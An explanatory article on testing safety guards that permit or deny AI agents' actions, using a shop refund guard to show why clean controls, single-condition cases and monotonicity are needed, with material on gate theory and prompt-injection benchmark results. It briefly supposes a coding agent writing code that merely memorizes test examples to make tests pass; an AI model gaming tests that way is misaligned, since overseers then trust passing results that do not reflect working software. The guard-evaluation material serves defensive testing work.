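# Control cases in safety-guard tests: ruling out a guard that denies everything

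## What a guard test records, and how denying everything passes it

A safety guard checks each action a system proposes and permits or denies it before it runs. Developers put guards around AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses actions such as changing a booking or paying out money. The guard should stop a forbidden action even if the model misapplies its instructions or a user gives the model false information.

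In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied an airline-booking agent whose tools carry out any well-formed command, even a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids. They placed short deterministic programs in front of the booking database. Each program reads the proposed command and the current state of the database, then returns either allow or reject. A rejected command does not run, and the agent receives a reason and can try something else.

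A *proposal* is an action that the agent submits to the guard for a decision. A *condition* is one requirement that a proposal must meet, and a *rule* is the part of the guard that enforces it. Some mechanisms can return a third answer besides pass and reject. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a design for checking an agent's work, has gates that return "incapacity" when they cannot reach either result. A tester can still sort such answers into two groups by checking whether the action runs afterwards.

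### Six proposals and four guards

Consider an agent that issues refunds for an online shop. Its guard permits a refund only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The order belongs to the customer who asks.
2. The order is at most 30 days old.
3. The amount does not exceed the price the customer paid.
4. The money returns to the card that paid for the order.
5. No earlier refund exists for the order.

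The last three conditions resemble the behaviour of a real payment service. According to Stripe's *Create a refund*, refunds go to the card originally charged, and Stripe returns an error if the charge has already been fully refunded or the requested refund is more than what is left on it. Stripe allows several partial refunds until nothing is left, whereas the example forbids any second refund. Conditions 1 and 2 are the shop's own policy.

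A test of the guard uses six proposals. In the first, a customer who paid $80 twelve days ago asks for $80 back on the same card, and the shop has not refunded the order before. This proposal is a *clean control*: it meets every condition, so the guard must permit it. Each of the other five changes one fact so that one condition fails. These are *violating cases*, and the guard must deny them. The table gives the decisions of four guards: a correct one, one that denies every proposal (a *deny-all guard*), one that permits every proposal, and one whose rule 2, the age check, is dead, meaning it never leads to a denial.

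| Proposal | Fact changed | Correct guard | Deny-all guard | Allow-all guard | Guard with dead rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean control | none | permits | denies (wrong) | permits | permits |
| Case 1 | the order belongs to another customer | denies | denies | permits (wrong) | denies |
| Case 2 | the order is 45 days old | denies | denies | permits (wrong) | permits (wrong) |
| Case 3 | the amount is $95 | denies | denies | permits (wrong) | denies |
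| Case 4 | the money goes to another card | denies | denies | permits (wrong) | denies |
| Case 5 | the shop has already refunded the order | denies | denies | permits (wrong) | denies |

The allow-all guard fails all five violating cases, and the guard with the dead rule fails one. The correct guard and the deny-all guard both rightly deny all five, so their records on these cases are identical. Each achieves a *zero-failure result*, meaning that it permitted no violating case. Fifty more violating cases would only add fifty more matching denials, because doing nothing satisfies any requirement that only forbids things. The two guards' columns differ only in the first row of the table.

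The clean control is no use by itself either. The allow-all guard passes it, and so does the guard with the dead rule.

Even with all six cases, a percentage alone can mislead. The deny-all guard and the guard with the dead rule each decide five of six proposals correctly, or 83%, although the first never permits a refund and the second permits refunds on orders of any age. With a hundred violating cases and one clean control, the deny-all guard would score 99%. The record therefore needs a separate line for the decision on the clean control, next to the number of violating cases the guard permitted.

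### How a guard comes to deny everything

Ordinary faults can turn a shop's guard into one that denies everything. Many guards *fail closed*, meaning that they deny the request when something goes wrong inside them. *Cognitive Admission Control* (2026) describes a controller that approves consequential actions by software agents. The controller must never issue a permit when it does not support an input or when a check runs past its limits. This is sensible where a wrong permit does serious damage. But if the refund guard follows the same design and loses its connection to the order database, it can no longer confirm who owns an order or how old the order is, so it denies every refund.

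Reddy and colleagues made the opposite choice. If one of their gates crashes, the surrounding software records the error and lets the command run, because they did not want bugs in the gates to block legitimate work. With that design, the same lost connection would make the refund guard allow everything, and the five violating cases would reveal the fault at once. Those cases would never reveal a guard that denies everything, so the more cautious design, which denies when it fails, depends more on a clean control.

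A guard can also deny nearly everything for one type of action while working for others. Reddy and colleagues compared each denial by their gates with a reference solution for the task. The gate for cancellations issued 161 denials, and the reference solution avoided the blocked action every time. The gate for baggage changes issued 42, and 40 of those blocked a change that the reference solution makes. A test that contained only forbidden cancellations and baggage changes might well have given both gates a perfect score. These figures are shares of denials, so they don't give the *over-blocking rate*, which is the share of legitimate proposals that a guard denies. Calculating that rate also requires counting the legitimate proposals that the guard let through.

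### When the test looks at effects

Some tests record the guard's decisions, as the table does. Others record only outcomes, such as whether money moved or a secret file's content appeared somewhere. A test of the second type can record no harm for reasons unrelated to the guard.

*Doc2Harness* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a benchmark where language models build the software that surrounds a coding agent. In one test, a script instructs the finished software to read a link that points to a file outside the permitted folder. The test passes if the file's content never reaches the model. This can happen because the software blocked the read, or because its reading tool is broken and cannot read any file. Ge and colleagues call the second outcome a *vacuous pass*, meaning that the test passes although the feature under test never ran.

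Their remedy includes a second link of the same kind that points inside the permitted folder. If the software fails to read this link, the original test counts as a failure, whatever its own result was. The second link is a clean control that catches software that refuses all links. Ge and colleagues also open the forbidden link with a shell command to which the restriction does not apply, to confirm that the outside file exists and is readable. Of their 328 test cases, 130 depend on at least one control of this general kind.

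The shell-command check is close to what might be called a *guard-off control*, a violating case that the tester runs with the guard removed to show that the forbidden effect would otherwise occur. The refund example needs one wherever the tester checks only whether money moved. Case 4 asks for a refund to a different card, but Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* lists the original payment method as the only possible destination. The money would not move on Stripe with or without rule 4, so a tester who checked only the card statement would credit the guard for a restriction that Stripe imposes.

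### Controls in the laboratory and in drug trials

Control cases are much older than software guards. *The controls that got out of control* (Schneider, 2025) gives the usual definitions in the life sciences. The tested variable should not affect a negative control, often because the control lacks the treatment or a crucial ingredient. A positive control receives a treatment already known to produce the expected outcome, which confirms that the procedure works.

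A standard test for eye irritants, set out in *Laser Light-Based Opacitometer ‘Peira LLBO 180’*, uses ethanol and salt water as controls on the corneas of cattle. Ethanol, a known irritant, must produce a reaction, and salt water must not. The salt water is there to check that the test conditions do not cause irritation by themselves. It corresponds to the clean refund, and ethanol corresponds to a violating case.

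One component of an early COVID-19 test behaved much like a deny-all guard. The kits that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began distributing on February 5, 2020 looked for three stretches of the virus's genetic material, called N1, N2 and N3. Within several days, laboratories reported signals where there was no virus. Lee, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus*, ran the kit's reactions with water in place of genetic material, and the N3 component gave a signal in 97% of them because two of its ingredients were binding to each other and setting off the reaction. Only samples without virus could expose this fault, since a signal was the right answer for samples from infected patients. *Nucleic Acid and Immunological Diagnostics for SARS-CoV-2*, an overview of such tests, states that any signal from the water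 control makes the entire set of results suspect.

The guard-off control also has a laboratory counterpart. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) describes a search for compounds that stop bacteria from forming biofilm, a protective layer that can make them more resistant to antibiotics. One plate receives no compound, and biofilm must grow on it. Without that check, a batch of bacteria that never forms biofilm would make every compound look like a perfect inhibitor. Another plate receives an antibiotic that stops biofilm completely, to show that inhibition is possible under the experiment's conditions.

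The five violating cases lack what drug regulators call *assay sensitivity*. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the US edition of an international guideline, defines this as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. It matters most when a trial aims to show no difference. If patients do equally well on a new drug and an established one, both drugs may have worked, or neither may have had any effect in this trial because the patients skipped their doses or would have recovered anyway. The results would look the same in either case. A trial that finds a difference does not have this problem, because the finding shows that the trial could detect one.

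Claims about side effects have the same weakness and are a closer match for a guard test. A company may report that a side effect was no more common on its drug than on a placebo. Under the guideline, interpreting that result requires knowing that the side effect would have shown up if the drug had caused it, so the trial should ordinarily include another treatment that does cause it. A zero-failure result is the same kind of claim, that no forbidden refund went through. The guard-off control shows that a forbidden refund could have gone through, and the clean control shows that the guard does not give the same answer to everything.

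According to the same guideline, a company has a strong reason to be careful in a trial that aims to show a difference, because careless work tends to hide the difference. That reason is much weaker when the aim is to show no difference. A tester whose guard test contains only violating cases also has this weaker incentive. A misspelled field, an expired login or an order number that does not exist may well lead the guard to deny the proposal, and the tester then records a success. In a clean control, the same mistakes would show up as a failure, and someone would look into it.

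Regulators accept a substitute for direct proof of assay sensitivity. A company can show that its new trial closely followed earlier trials of similar design that reliably separated effective from ineffective treatments. The equivalent argument for a guard, that it permitted legitimate refunds last month, is poor because a software connection can fail between one run and the next. Guard testers also have little need for this substitute, since a clean control usually takes one more call to the guard, whereas a placebo group can leave sick people without treatment.

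### Negative control or positive control

If the guard is treated as a detector and a denial as its signal, the clean refund is a negative control because, like water in a virus test, it contains nothing to detect. But Ge and colleagues call their readable link a *positive* control because an effect has to appear, namely the file's content reaching the model. Reddy and colleagues use "negative control" differently, for whole sets of tasks where they expected their gates to add little, such as a retail domain whose tools already reject forbidden commands.

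Hunter and colleagues found that "positive control" and "negative control" lack precise definitions in the basic sciences too. In some studies the negative control group receives no intervention, and in others it receives the current standard treatment. They dropped both terms from their own scheme and sorted controls by whether the expected outcome is zero. The term "clean control" avoids the problem more simply by describing the proposal, which meets every condition. The guard must therefore permit it, whichever outcome a tester calls positive.

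## What a zero-failure result proves: the logical argument

A correct guard and a deny-all guard had identical records on the five violating refunds because of the type of requirement that violating cases test. Computer scientists worked out the general point decades ago for programs that run several processes at once.

### Safety and liveness

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, divided what one must prove about such a program into *safety properties*, which claim that something will not happen, and *liveness properties*, which claim that something must happen. In Owicki and Lamport's (1982) wording, safety means that something bad never happens, and liveness means that something good eventually does.

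Lamport's first example is a buffer that holds up to b messages. One process adds messages and another removes them. The safety property is that the first process never adds to a full buffer and the second never takes from an empty one, so the number of messages stays between 0 and b. Lamport proved this for a short program, but a program whose processes do nothing would also satisfy it, since the buffer starts empty and stays empty. Lamport's later tutorial *Liveness* makes the same point about mutual exclusion, the requirement that two processes never run a protected section of code at the same time. An algorithm in which no process ever enters that section satisfies the requirement trivially.

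Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined the two ideas formally in *Defining Liveness*. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states (if a program stops, its last state repeats forever) and a property P as a set of executions.

- P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P. The bad thing happens at an identifiable point, and nothing later repairs it.
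- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation that puts the whole execution in P. Nothing that has happened so far can rule out the good thing.

They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For instance, a program is totally correct if it never stops with a wrong answer (safety) and does eventually stop (liveness). Similarly, a refund guard works if no forbidden refund goes out (safety) and every legitimate refund eventually does (liveness). The five violating cases test only the safety property.

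A guard that denies everything satisfies every safety policy about external effects, such as money moved or emails sent, unless the policy forbids all behaviour. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a mathematical study of guards for AI agents, defines policies in terms of such effects. A blocked action adds nothing to the sequence of effects, so a sequence that was acceptable before the block is still acceptable after it. If the guard blocks every action, the sequence stays empty, and any safety policy that allows some behaviour accepts the empty sequence. The result does not extend to all safety properties. Alpern and Schneider count deadlock freedom as a safety property, and also the requirement that a variable x change at every step. An idle program can violate the first and always violates the second.

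In a clean control, the tester needs to require that the guard permit a legitimate refund when the agent proposes it. This is stricter than liveness, which would require only that the guard permit the refund eventually. No finite test can refute a liveness property, because a guard that denies the refund today might permit it tomorrow.

### Soundness and transparency

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* characterised the security policies that a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a program as it runs. As Basin and co-authors (2012) summarise it, only policies that a safety property can describe are enforceable in this way. If the policy concerns external effects, a deny-all guard enforces it too, so judging a guard requires a criterion besides enforcement.

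Ray supplies both criteria for agents that use tools. A *gate* is a function that takes the effects so far, the proposed action and the scores of any judges, which are models that estimate whether an action breaks a policy. It returns allow, block or a substitute action. Ray then defines three terms:

- A gate is *sound* if its effects never break the policy, whatever stream of proposals it receives.
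- A gate is *transparent* if, whenever the whole stream of proposals complies with the policy, every action in it goes through unchanged.
- *Utility loss* is the probability that the gate alters an action, given that the proposed action complies.

For a guard that only permits or denies, utility loss is the over-blocking rate. The deny-all guard is sound but has a utility loss of 1, the worst possible value, while the allow-all guard is transparent, with a utility loss of 0, but not sound. One permitted violating case refutes soundness, and one denied clean control refutes transparency if the proposals before it also complied. No finite test can prove either property, since both definitions cover every possible stream.

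Some monitors can enforce rules that a gate cannot. Ray credits Ligatti, Bauer and Walker with the theory of *edit automata*, monitors that can hold an action back and insert it later. Such a monitor can ensure that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation by holding each payment until the confirmation arrives, then releasing both. A gate cannot do this transparently, because it must decide before the payment runs. It cannot undo an allowed payment if no confirmation comes, and blocking the payment harms a customer who would have confirmed.

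The payment rule is a liveness property, but a deny-all guard still satisfies it, because if no payments are made, none need to be confirmed. A liveness requirement rules out a deny-all guard only if the guard can't control the event that triggers the obligation, such as a customer's request for a refund.

### When a guard can be both

If a guard fails a clean control, its developer might say that no guard is perfect. Whether that is a good excuse depends on what the guard has to judge.

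Ray proves that a gate can be both sound and transparent for a policy exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate can recognise which sequences of effects are still acceptable. The theorem assumes an *oracle* that correctly answers every yes-or-no question the policy depends on. A daily cap on transfers to each recipient meets this assumption because the gate only has to add up amounts. A ban on emailing personal information to unapproved recipients does not meet it in practice, because a fallible judge has to decide what counts as personal information. The five refund conditions are database lookups, so a sound and transparent refund guard is possible as long as the records are right, and denying a clean control is then an avoidable error.

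Two papers from 2026 prove that no guard can judge whole programs perfectly. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, call a guardrail *sound* for a set of dangerous programs if it blocks every member of the set, and *complete* if it blocks nothing else. They define danger by behaviour, so if one program is dangerous, every program that computes the same function is also dangerous, however it is written. No algorithm can be both sound and complete for such a set, because it would have to decide, for any program, whether it behaves like the dangerous one, which Rice's theorem proves impossible. A guardrail that blocks every program is still sound under this definition.

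The proof allows programs unlimited running time. Franco and Gershenson also consider the narrower set of programs that match the dangerous one within a fixed number of steps. A sound and complete guardrail exists for this set: it runs both programs for that many steps and compares them. However, a copy of the dangerous program falls outside the set if it first uses up those steps on something else.

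Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that reads a program's code and admits it only on finite evidence that a machine can check. Suppose programs must never perform a certain operation. Running a program long enough exposes any violation, but no set of checkable rules can certify every safe program without also certifying an unsafe one. To prove this, Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. If the rules certified this program, it would find the certificate and violate the rule. Rules that certify only safe programs therefore never certify this one. Its search never ends, so it is safe, but the gatekeeper does not admit it.

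This result also assumes that the programs can express any computation and run without a time limit, and that the rule concerns their visible behaviour. The difficulty comes from programs written to exploit the gatekeeper. In a simulation with 2.2 million random programs, 1.6% were unsafe, and a trial run of 128 steps caught all the unsafe ones whose status Pérez-Acle could settle.

Pérez-Acle's remedy is useful for choosing clean controls. Let P be the set of permitted programs, O the smaller set that the gatekeeper has an obligation to admit, and A the set it does admit. The gatekeeper does its job if

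O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

In words, the guard admits everything it must and nothing forbidden, and it may admit or deny the remaining harmless programs. A deny-all guard, for which A is empty, satisfies the formula only if O is also empty, so a single member of O rules it out. A clean control for this type of guard should therefore come from O, and the developer should state what O contains before the test. Otherwise, the developer can explain away any denial as optional. For example, the Linux kernel's verifier for eBPF extension programs rejects any program it cannot prove safe, so its denial of a harmless program does not indicate a fault.

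### The weight of the evidence

Probability gives a measure of how much a test result should change a tester's mind. The *likelihood ratio* compares how probable the result is under two hypotheses. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio.

A correct refund guard and one that denies everything would each deny all five violating cases with probability 1, so the likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses is 1. A tester who thought the odds were 9 to 1 in favour of the correct guard before the test should still think so afterwards.

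The table gives the probabilities for several guards, including one that denies half of all legitimate refunds at random.

| Guard | Denies all five violating cases | Permits the clean control | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deny-all | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Allow-all | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dead rule 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Denies half of legitimate refunds | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A single permitted control eliminates the deny-all guard completely, however likely that guard seemed beforehand, because its probability of permitting anything is zero.

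A denied control shows that the guard is not correct, but it is less informative about the cause, because the guard in the last row would also deny the control half the time. A permitted control is only weak evidence against that guard. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.5 = 2, which raises the odds in favor of a correct guard from 9:1 to 18:1, so detecting partial over-blocking takes more controls.

The zeros and ones in the table are correct only if the test makes no mistakes. Suppose a faulty script records "permitted" for 1% of denials. A deny-all guard then has a 1% chance of seeming to pass the clean control, and the ratio in favour of the correct guard drops from infinity to about 100. One proposal still gives strong evidence against a deny-all guard, while the violating cases give none.

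### Vacuity in model checking

Hardware engineers met the same problem in *model checking*, where software checks whether every possible behaviour of a design satisfies a given formula. A standard example is "every request is eventually acknowledged". If the environment never produces a request, a design satisfies this formula even when the part that sends acknowledgements does not work. The formula means "if a request is made, it is eventually acknowledged", and an if-then statement is true whenever its if-part is false.

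*Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) recounts how Beer and colleagues introduced *vacuity detection*, an automatic check for formulas that a design satisfies trivially. They reported that in hardware verification at IBM, typically 20% of formulas were trivially valid in the first runs, and that trivial validity always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or its environment. Kupferman and Vardi later extended the method to CTL*, a richer logic for describing behaviour over time.

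The method replaces part of a formula and runs the check again. In the example, the engineer could replace "acknowledged" with a condition that can never be true. If the design still passes, the original result did not depend on acknowledgements.

The same replacement works on a guard test. The claim under test is "if the guard permits a refund, the refund meets all five conditions". We can replace the second half with "the refund is for exactly one cent". On the five violating cases, both the deny-all guard and the correct guard satisfy this absurd claim, because neither permits anything. On the clean control, the correct guard permits an $80 refund, which breaks the absurd claim but satisfies the original one. The five conditions therefore affect the result only when the guard permits a refund.

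Hill warns against equating formal vacuity, which is a relation between a formula and a complete model of a system, with a vacuous pass, which is an event in running software. In one such pass, Hill's own verifier approved false figures after checking them against an empty file.

A zero-failure result from a deny-all guard differs from both of these cases. A model checker that finds vacuity has examined every behaviour of the model, but a guard test with no permitted proposal does not show whether the guard would permit some other proposal. Unlike Hill's verifier, the test script may have made every comparison it should. The correct result was a denial in all five cases, and the guard returned a denial each time. A log proving that all the comparisons ran would therefore not expose the problem.

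### Whether a deny-all guard is at least safe

One could object that this matters little for safety, because a deny-all guard, though useless, still stops every forbidden refund. A zero-failure result would then be good news whichever guard produced it.

The objection is right about the guard as it stands. Under Ray's definitions a deny-all guard is sound, and an operator who wants a complete stop after a security breach can rely on it while the stop lasts. But this depends on a narrow idea of harm, because Ray's policies cover only the effects that occur and the definition leaves out delays, retries and other consequences of a block. Pérez-Acle considers a program that runs forever without doing anything visible. It satisfies the rule against the forbidden operation and a rule against leaking secrets, but violates the rule that every request must eventually receive an answer.

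The larger problem is that a shop has to pay refunds. Once its staff notice that none are going out, they will repair or loosen the guard until some do, and the zero-failure result applies only to the guard before that change.

Ray had 23 judge models score 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, a security benchmark for agents. Of these, 97 were ordinary user tasks and 35 were goals that an attacker might plant. For each judge, a statistical procedure then chose the score above which to block, to keep the share of attacker goals that got through below a chosen target. With a target of 5%, the procedure blocked everything for all 23 judges, probably because the sample was small. Each calibration used about half of the 35 attacker goals. With 18 examples, the procedure must allow for a chance of about 1 in 19 that the next goal scores lower than all of them, which already exceeds 5%.

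At that setting no attacker goal gets through, but the judges deserve no credit for it, since a judge that scored the instructions by coin toss would have the same record. Ray reports what happened to one judge, the open language model Gemma-2-9B, as the target loosened:

| Target for missed attacker goals | Attacker goals missed | User tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% (blocks everything) | 100% |
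| 10% | 1.0% | 78.0% |
| 20% | 13.8% | not reported here |

At the 20% target, the upper end of the margin of error for missed goals was 26.4%, so the data do not establish that the judge met even that looser target. Nothing in the perfect record at the first setting indicated this. The test used bare instructions rather than tool calls in context, so the percentages may not apply to working agents.

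Ray also ran an agent with each of two gates, for 949 episodes per gate. Without a gate, attacks succeeded in 4.7% of episodes. A gate that blocked 78% of the agent's calls cut this to 0.4%, and the agent's success rate on its ordinary tasks fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. With a lighter gate, which used a different judge and blocked 12% of calls, attacks succeeded in 3.2% of episodes, a reduction too small to distinguish from chance.

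Blocking also changes what an agent proposes next, so a loosened guard may face proposals that never came up in the original test. In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, the stricter gate prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only when the gate was there. The lighter gate prevented 29 attacks, but 22 others succeeded only when it was there.

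## How to show that each rule denies on its own

Permitting a clean control shows that the refund guard doesn't deny everything, but not that each of its rules works. The six refund proposals exposed the dead age check only because case 2 broke only the age condition. A *single-condition suite* contains a clean control and, for each condition, one case that breaks that condition alone.

### Building the suite

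The construction assumes a policy in which every condition has to hold. If the conditions are c₁ to cₙ, each true or false for a given proposal, the guard should follow the formula

permit ⇔ c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ … ∧ cₙ,

where ∧ means "and". Logicians call such a formula a *conjunction*. The tester then works through four steps:

1. List the conditions in the written policy.
2. Write a proposal that meets all of them, submit it, and check that the guard permits it.
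3. For each condition, copy that proposal and change one fact, so that this condition fails and the others still hold.
4. Submit the n altered copies and check that the guard denies each one.

A guard with n rules passes if it denies n cases and permits one. *BeTaL-GBI* (2026) uses the same pattern, probing each of a policy's 16 gates and checking that the policy admits one clean case.

The list in step 1 should come from the policy, not the guard's code. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) warns that tests based on code cannot find a requirement the programmers never implemented. If the shop's developer forgot the age limit, the code would contain only four conditions, and a tester who copied them would write five cases that all pass.

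In the clean control, the shop pays the $80 refund and records it, so any later proposal for that order breaks condition 5. If the tester runs cases 1 to 4 on the same order, rule 5 will deny all of them even if rules 1 to 4 don't work. Each case therefore needs a new order, or the tester has to reset the database between cases.

Each altered value should be just past its limit. With an order of 45 days in case 2, a guard with its limit mistakenly set to 40 days would still pass the test. Hayhurst and colleagues recommend testing any comparison with a limit using a value slightly below it, one exactly on it and one slightly above. Case 2 should therefore use an order of 31 days, and case 3 should ask for $80.01. The permitted values belong in further clean controls.

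### The same tests in avionics

Aircraft software engineers arrived at this set of tests long ago. *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing* (Chilenski and Miller, 1994) described MC/DC, a criterion that requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can independently change the outcome. When Hayhurst and colleagues wrote, DO-178B was the main guidance that developers followed to get airborne software approved, and it required MC/DC for level A, the most critical class.

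The strict form of the criterion, *unique-cause* MC/DC, requires an *independence pair* for each condition. *An Efficient Algorithm for Generating Minimal Unique-Cause MC/DC Test cases* (2025) defines this as two tests that differ only in that condition and have different outcomes.

A conjunction allows only one way to build the pairs. The outcome is "permit" only when all conditions hold, so every pair must include the test in which they all hold. The other test must differ from it in a single condition. With n conditions, this gives the clean control and n tests that each violate one condition, for a total of n + 1. Hayhurst and colleagues list exactly these tests for an AND gate.

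Trying every combination of n conditions would take 2ⁿ tests. The refund guard would need a manageable 32, but the number doubles with each added condition. In one of the tutorial's exercises, testing all combinations of 36 inputs at 100 tests per second would take almost 22 years, whereas 37 tests take less than half a second. Expressions this large occur in real software. The software of five airborne systems contained two with 36 or more conditions.

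A looser form, *masking* MC/DC, lets other conditions change within a pair as long as they cannot affect the outcome. *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection* (2025) puts the minimum for N conditions at 2√N tests, rounded up, against N + 1 for the strict form, so five conditions would need at least five tests instead of six. Masking does not reduce the number of tests for the refund guard, because the two forms are identical for a pure conjunction.

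MC/DC measures how thoroughly tests exercise a program's code. A company that buys its guard from a vendor may never see the code, but it can still apply the same pattern to the conditions of its policy. Xu, Shrestha and Shen (2018) applied MC/DC to policies in XACML, a standard language for access rules, in *Automated Coverage-Based Testing of XACML Policies*.

### Which case catches which fault

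A *mutant* is a copy of the guard with one deliberate fault. The table lists ten mutants of the refund guard and the proposals each one gets wrong.

| Mutant | Clean control | Violating cases it permits | Caught by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies everything | denies | none | clean control |
| Permits everything | permits | 1 to 5 | any violating case |
| No ownership rule | permits | 1 | case 1 |
| No age rule | permits | 2 | case 2 |
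| No amount rule | permits | 3 | case 3 |
| No card rule | permits | 4 | case 4 |
| No earlier-refund rule | permits | 5 | case 5 |
| Age condition negated (order must be over 30 days old) | denies | 2 | clean control, case 2 |
| Age and amount joined by OR (either one is enough) | permits | 2 and 3 | cases 2 and 3 |
| Every AND replaced by OR | permits | 1 to 5 | any violating case |

Each of the six proposals catches a mutant in the table that no other proposal catches, so a tester needs all six. Case 2, which is needed to catch the missing age rule, also catches the negated age condition and both OR faults. *Vulnerability Hierarchies in Access Control Configurations* (Kuhn, 2011) studies relationships of this kind, in which a test that detects one class of fault always detects certain others too.

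Such a table is limited to the faults its author thought of. *Bounded Loops* recommends measuring a gate against defects that someone else wrote, because authors record how their gate is too permissive and overlook how it is too strict. The table has the same bias. It has no row for a guard that denies every refund above $500 or one that denies every refund to a foreign card, and the six proposals would not catch either.

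### Masking

Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a 45-day-old order and wants the money on another card. The proposal breaks conditions 2 and 4. If rule 2 does not work, rule 4 still denies the refund, and the test appears to succeed. This is *masking*, where one rule's denial hides another rule's failure. Hayhurst and colleagues describe it in terms of an AND gate, where any false input masks all the others.

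A whole suite can miss a dead rule if every violating case breaks more than one condition. For example, five cases might break conditions 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 5, and 5 and 1. This suite looks more thorough than one with single violations because it breaks each condition twice. But if any one rule is dead, the guard still denies all five cases, because each case also breaks a condition that a working rule enforces. The same is true if rules 1 and 3 are both dead.

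An exercise in the NASA tutorial contains a less obvious example. An aircraft may start a ground test only if a user has requested it, the maintenance system is valid, the aircraft's weight is on its wheels, engine 1 is off and engine 2 is off. The exercise supplies six tests, the right number for five conditions, and the software gives the right answer in all of them. But engine 2 is running in only one test, and engine 1 is also running in that test. Software that ignored engine 2 would pass all six tests and could start a ground test with that engine running. The missing test has engine 2 running and the other four conditions met.

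Realistic attacks tend to mask broken rules, because a fraudster has no reason to violate only one condition. Someone who requests a $95 refund to his own card for a stranger's 45-day-old order violates four conditions at once. The guard would still deny the refund if three of the four rules did not work. Such a scenario is worth running to check whether the guard as a whole stops a known fraud, but it cannot replace cases that each violate one condition.

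### What six decisions prove

Five conditions have 32 combinations of true and false. The suite covers only the one in which every condition holds and the five in which exactly one fails. The tester has not observed the guard's decision on the other 26, which all contain two or more failures.

Two assumptions are enough to settle all 26:

- **Only the conditions count.** The guard gives the same decision to any two proposals that meet and break the same conditions.
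- **Monotonicity.** Breaking a further condition never turns a denial into a permission.

The guard denied case 2, which breaks condition 2 alone. By monotonicity, it also denies a proposal that breaks conditions 2 and 4, because that proposal only adds a violation of condition 4 to case 2. The same argument works for any combination of two or more failures, because each combination adds violations to a case that breaks one of the failed conditions alone.

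In symbols, let x and y be combinations, and write x ≤ y if every condition that holds in x also holds in y. Let g(x) be 1 if the guard permits x and 0 if it denies x. Monotonicity means that x ≤ y implies g(x) ≤ g(y). Let eᵢ be the case in which only condition i fails. If condition i fails in x, then x ≤ eᵢ, so

g(x) ≤ g(eᵢ) = 0.

The guard therefore denies every combination with a failure, and the clean control shows that it permits the one without. Proving this takes at least six tests. The deny-all guard and the five guards that each lack one rule all satisfy both assumptions, and each of these six guards fails only one test in the suite, a different one each time.

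Without monotonicity, the suite fixes six decisions and leaves the other 26 open, so 2²⁶ different guards, about 67 million, would pass it. A programmer could produce one of them by mistyping `age_ok && card_ok`, which requires both checks to succeed, as `age_ok == card_ok`, which requires only that they agree. In the clean control both checks succeed, so the guard permits the refund. In cases 2 and 4 one succeeds and the other fails, so the guard correctly denies both. But if the order is too old and the money goes to another card, both checks fail, and the guard permits the refund because they agree. Hayhurst and colleagues describe a similar problem for OR, which the minimum tests do not distinguish from "exclusive or", which is false when both inputs are true.

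Monotonicity is a reasonable assumption if each rule checks its own condition separately and can only deny, and if nothing can overrule a denial. The airline gates that Reddy and colleagues built nearly fit this description, but they let the command run when a gate crashes. If a crash also stops the later gates from running, a second violation that crashes an early gate could turn a denial into a permission. A language model that scores the whole proposal at once may not be monotonic either, since an added violation might lower the score. In either case, a tester with only five conditions should run all 32 combinations.

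### The guard that permits only the control

Even testing all 32 combinations would not catch an *exact-match guard*, which stores the clean control's order number, customer, amount and card, and permits a refund only when all four match. This guard passes the whole suite but denies every real customer's refund.

This guard satisfies monotonicity because it never permits a proposal with a violation. It breaks the other assumption because it permits one proposal and denies another when both meet all five conditions. As with the deny-all guard, adding more violating cases cannot expose it. A second clean control with a different order would, unless the guard had stored that one too.

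A developer might create an exact-match guard by accident, for example by leaving a test account on a list of automatic approvals while the real rules fail and deny everyone else. A coding agent told to make the tests pass might also write code that fits the examples too closely. In *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches*, Castle and Rubeck (2026) describe a method for repairing software with such agents and warn that a corrected example without the reason behind it "can invite memorization". They compared three ways of applying the lessons of eight approved examples to a program. All three resulting programs passed the eight examples, but only 14, 16 and 17 of 21 held-back cases. The comparison used a single model and order of cases, and the programs clearly generalized beyond the examples, but not well enough to match their perfect scores on the known cases.

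### Conditions that cannot fail alone

Suppose the shop adds the condition that the order exists. A missing order belongs to nobody, so a proposal that breaks this condition also breaks the ownership condition. Step 3 of the construction then fails, because no proposal can break the existence condition alone.

Avionics testers have a related problem when a condition appears twice, as in "(A and B) or (A and C)", because they cannot change one A and hold the other fixed. *EQ-Robin* (2025), a paper on generating such tests, notes that full unique-cause coverage of a condition can be impossible when its independence pair is missing.

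Whether this matters for the refund guard depends on how the ownership rule handles a missing order. If the ownership rule correctly denies the refund, removing the existence rule changes no decision, so a test of decisions has no fault to find. If the ownership rule crashes and the guard then allows the refund, the existence rule is essential. The tester should therefore still submit a refund request for a missing order and record the denial as evidence about the two rules together.

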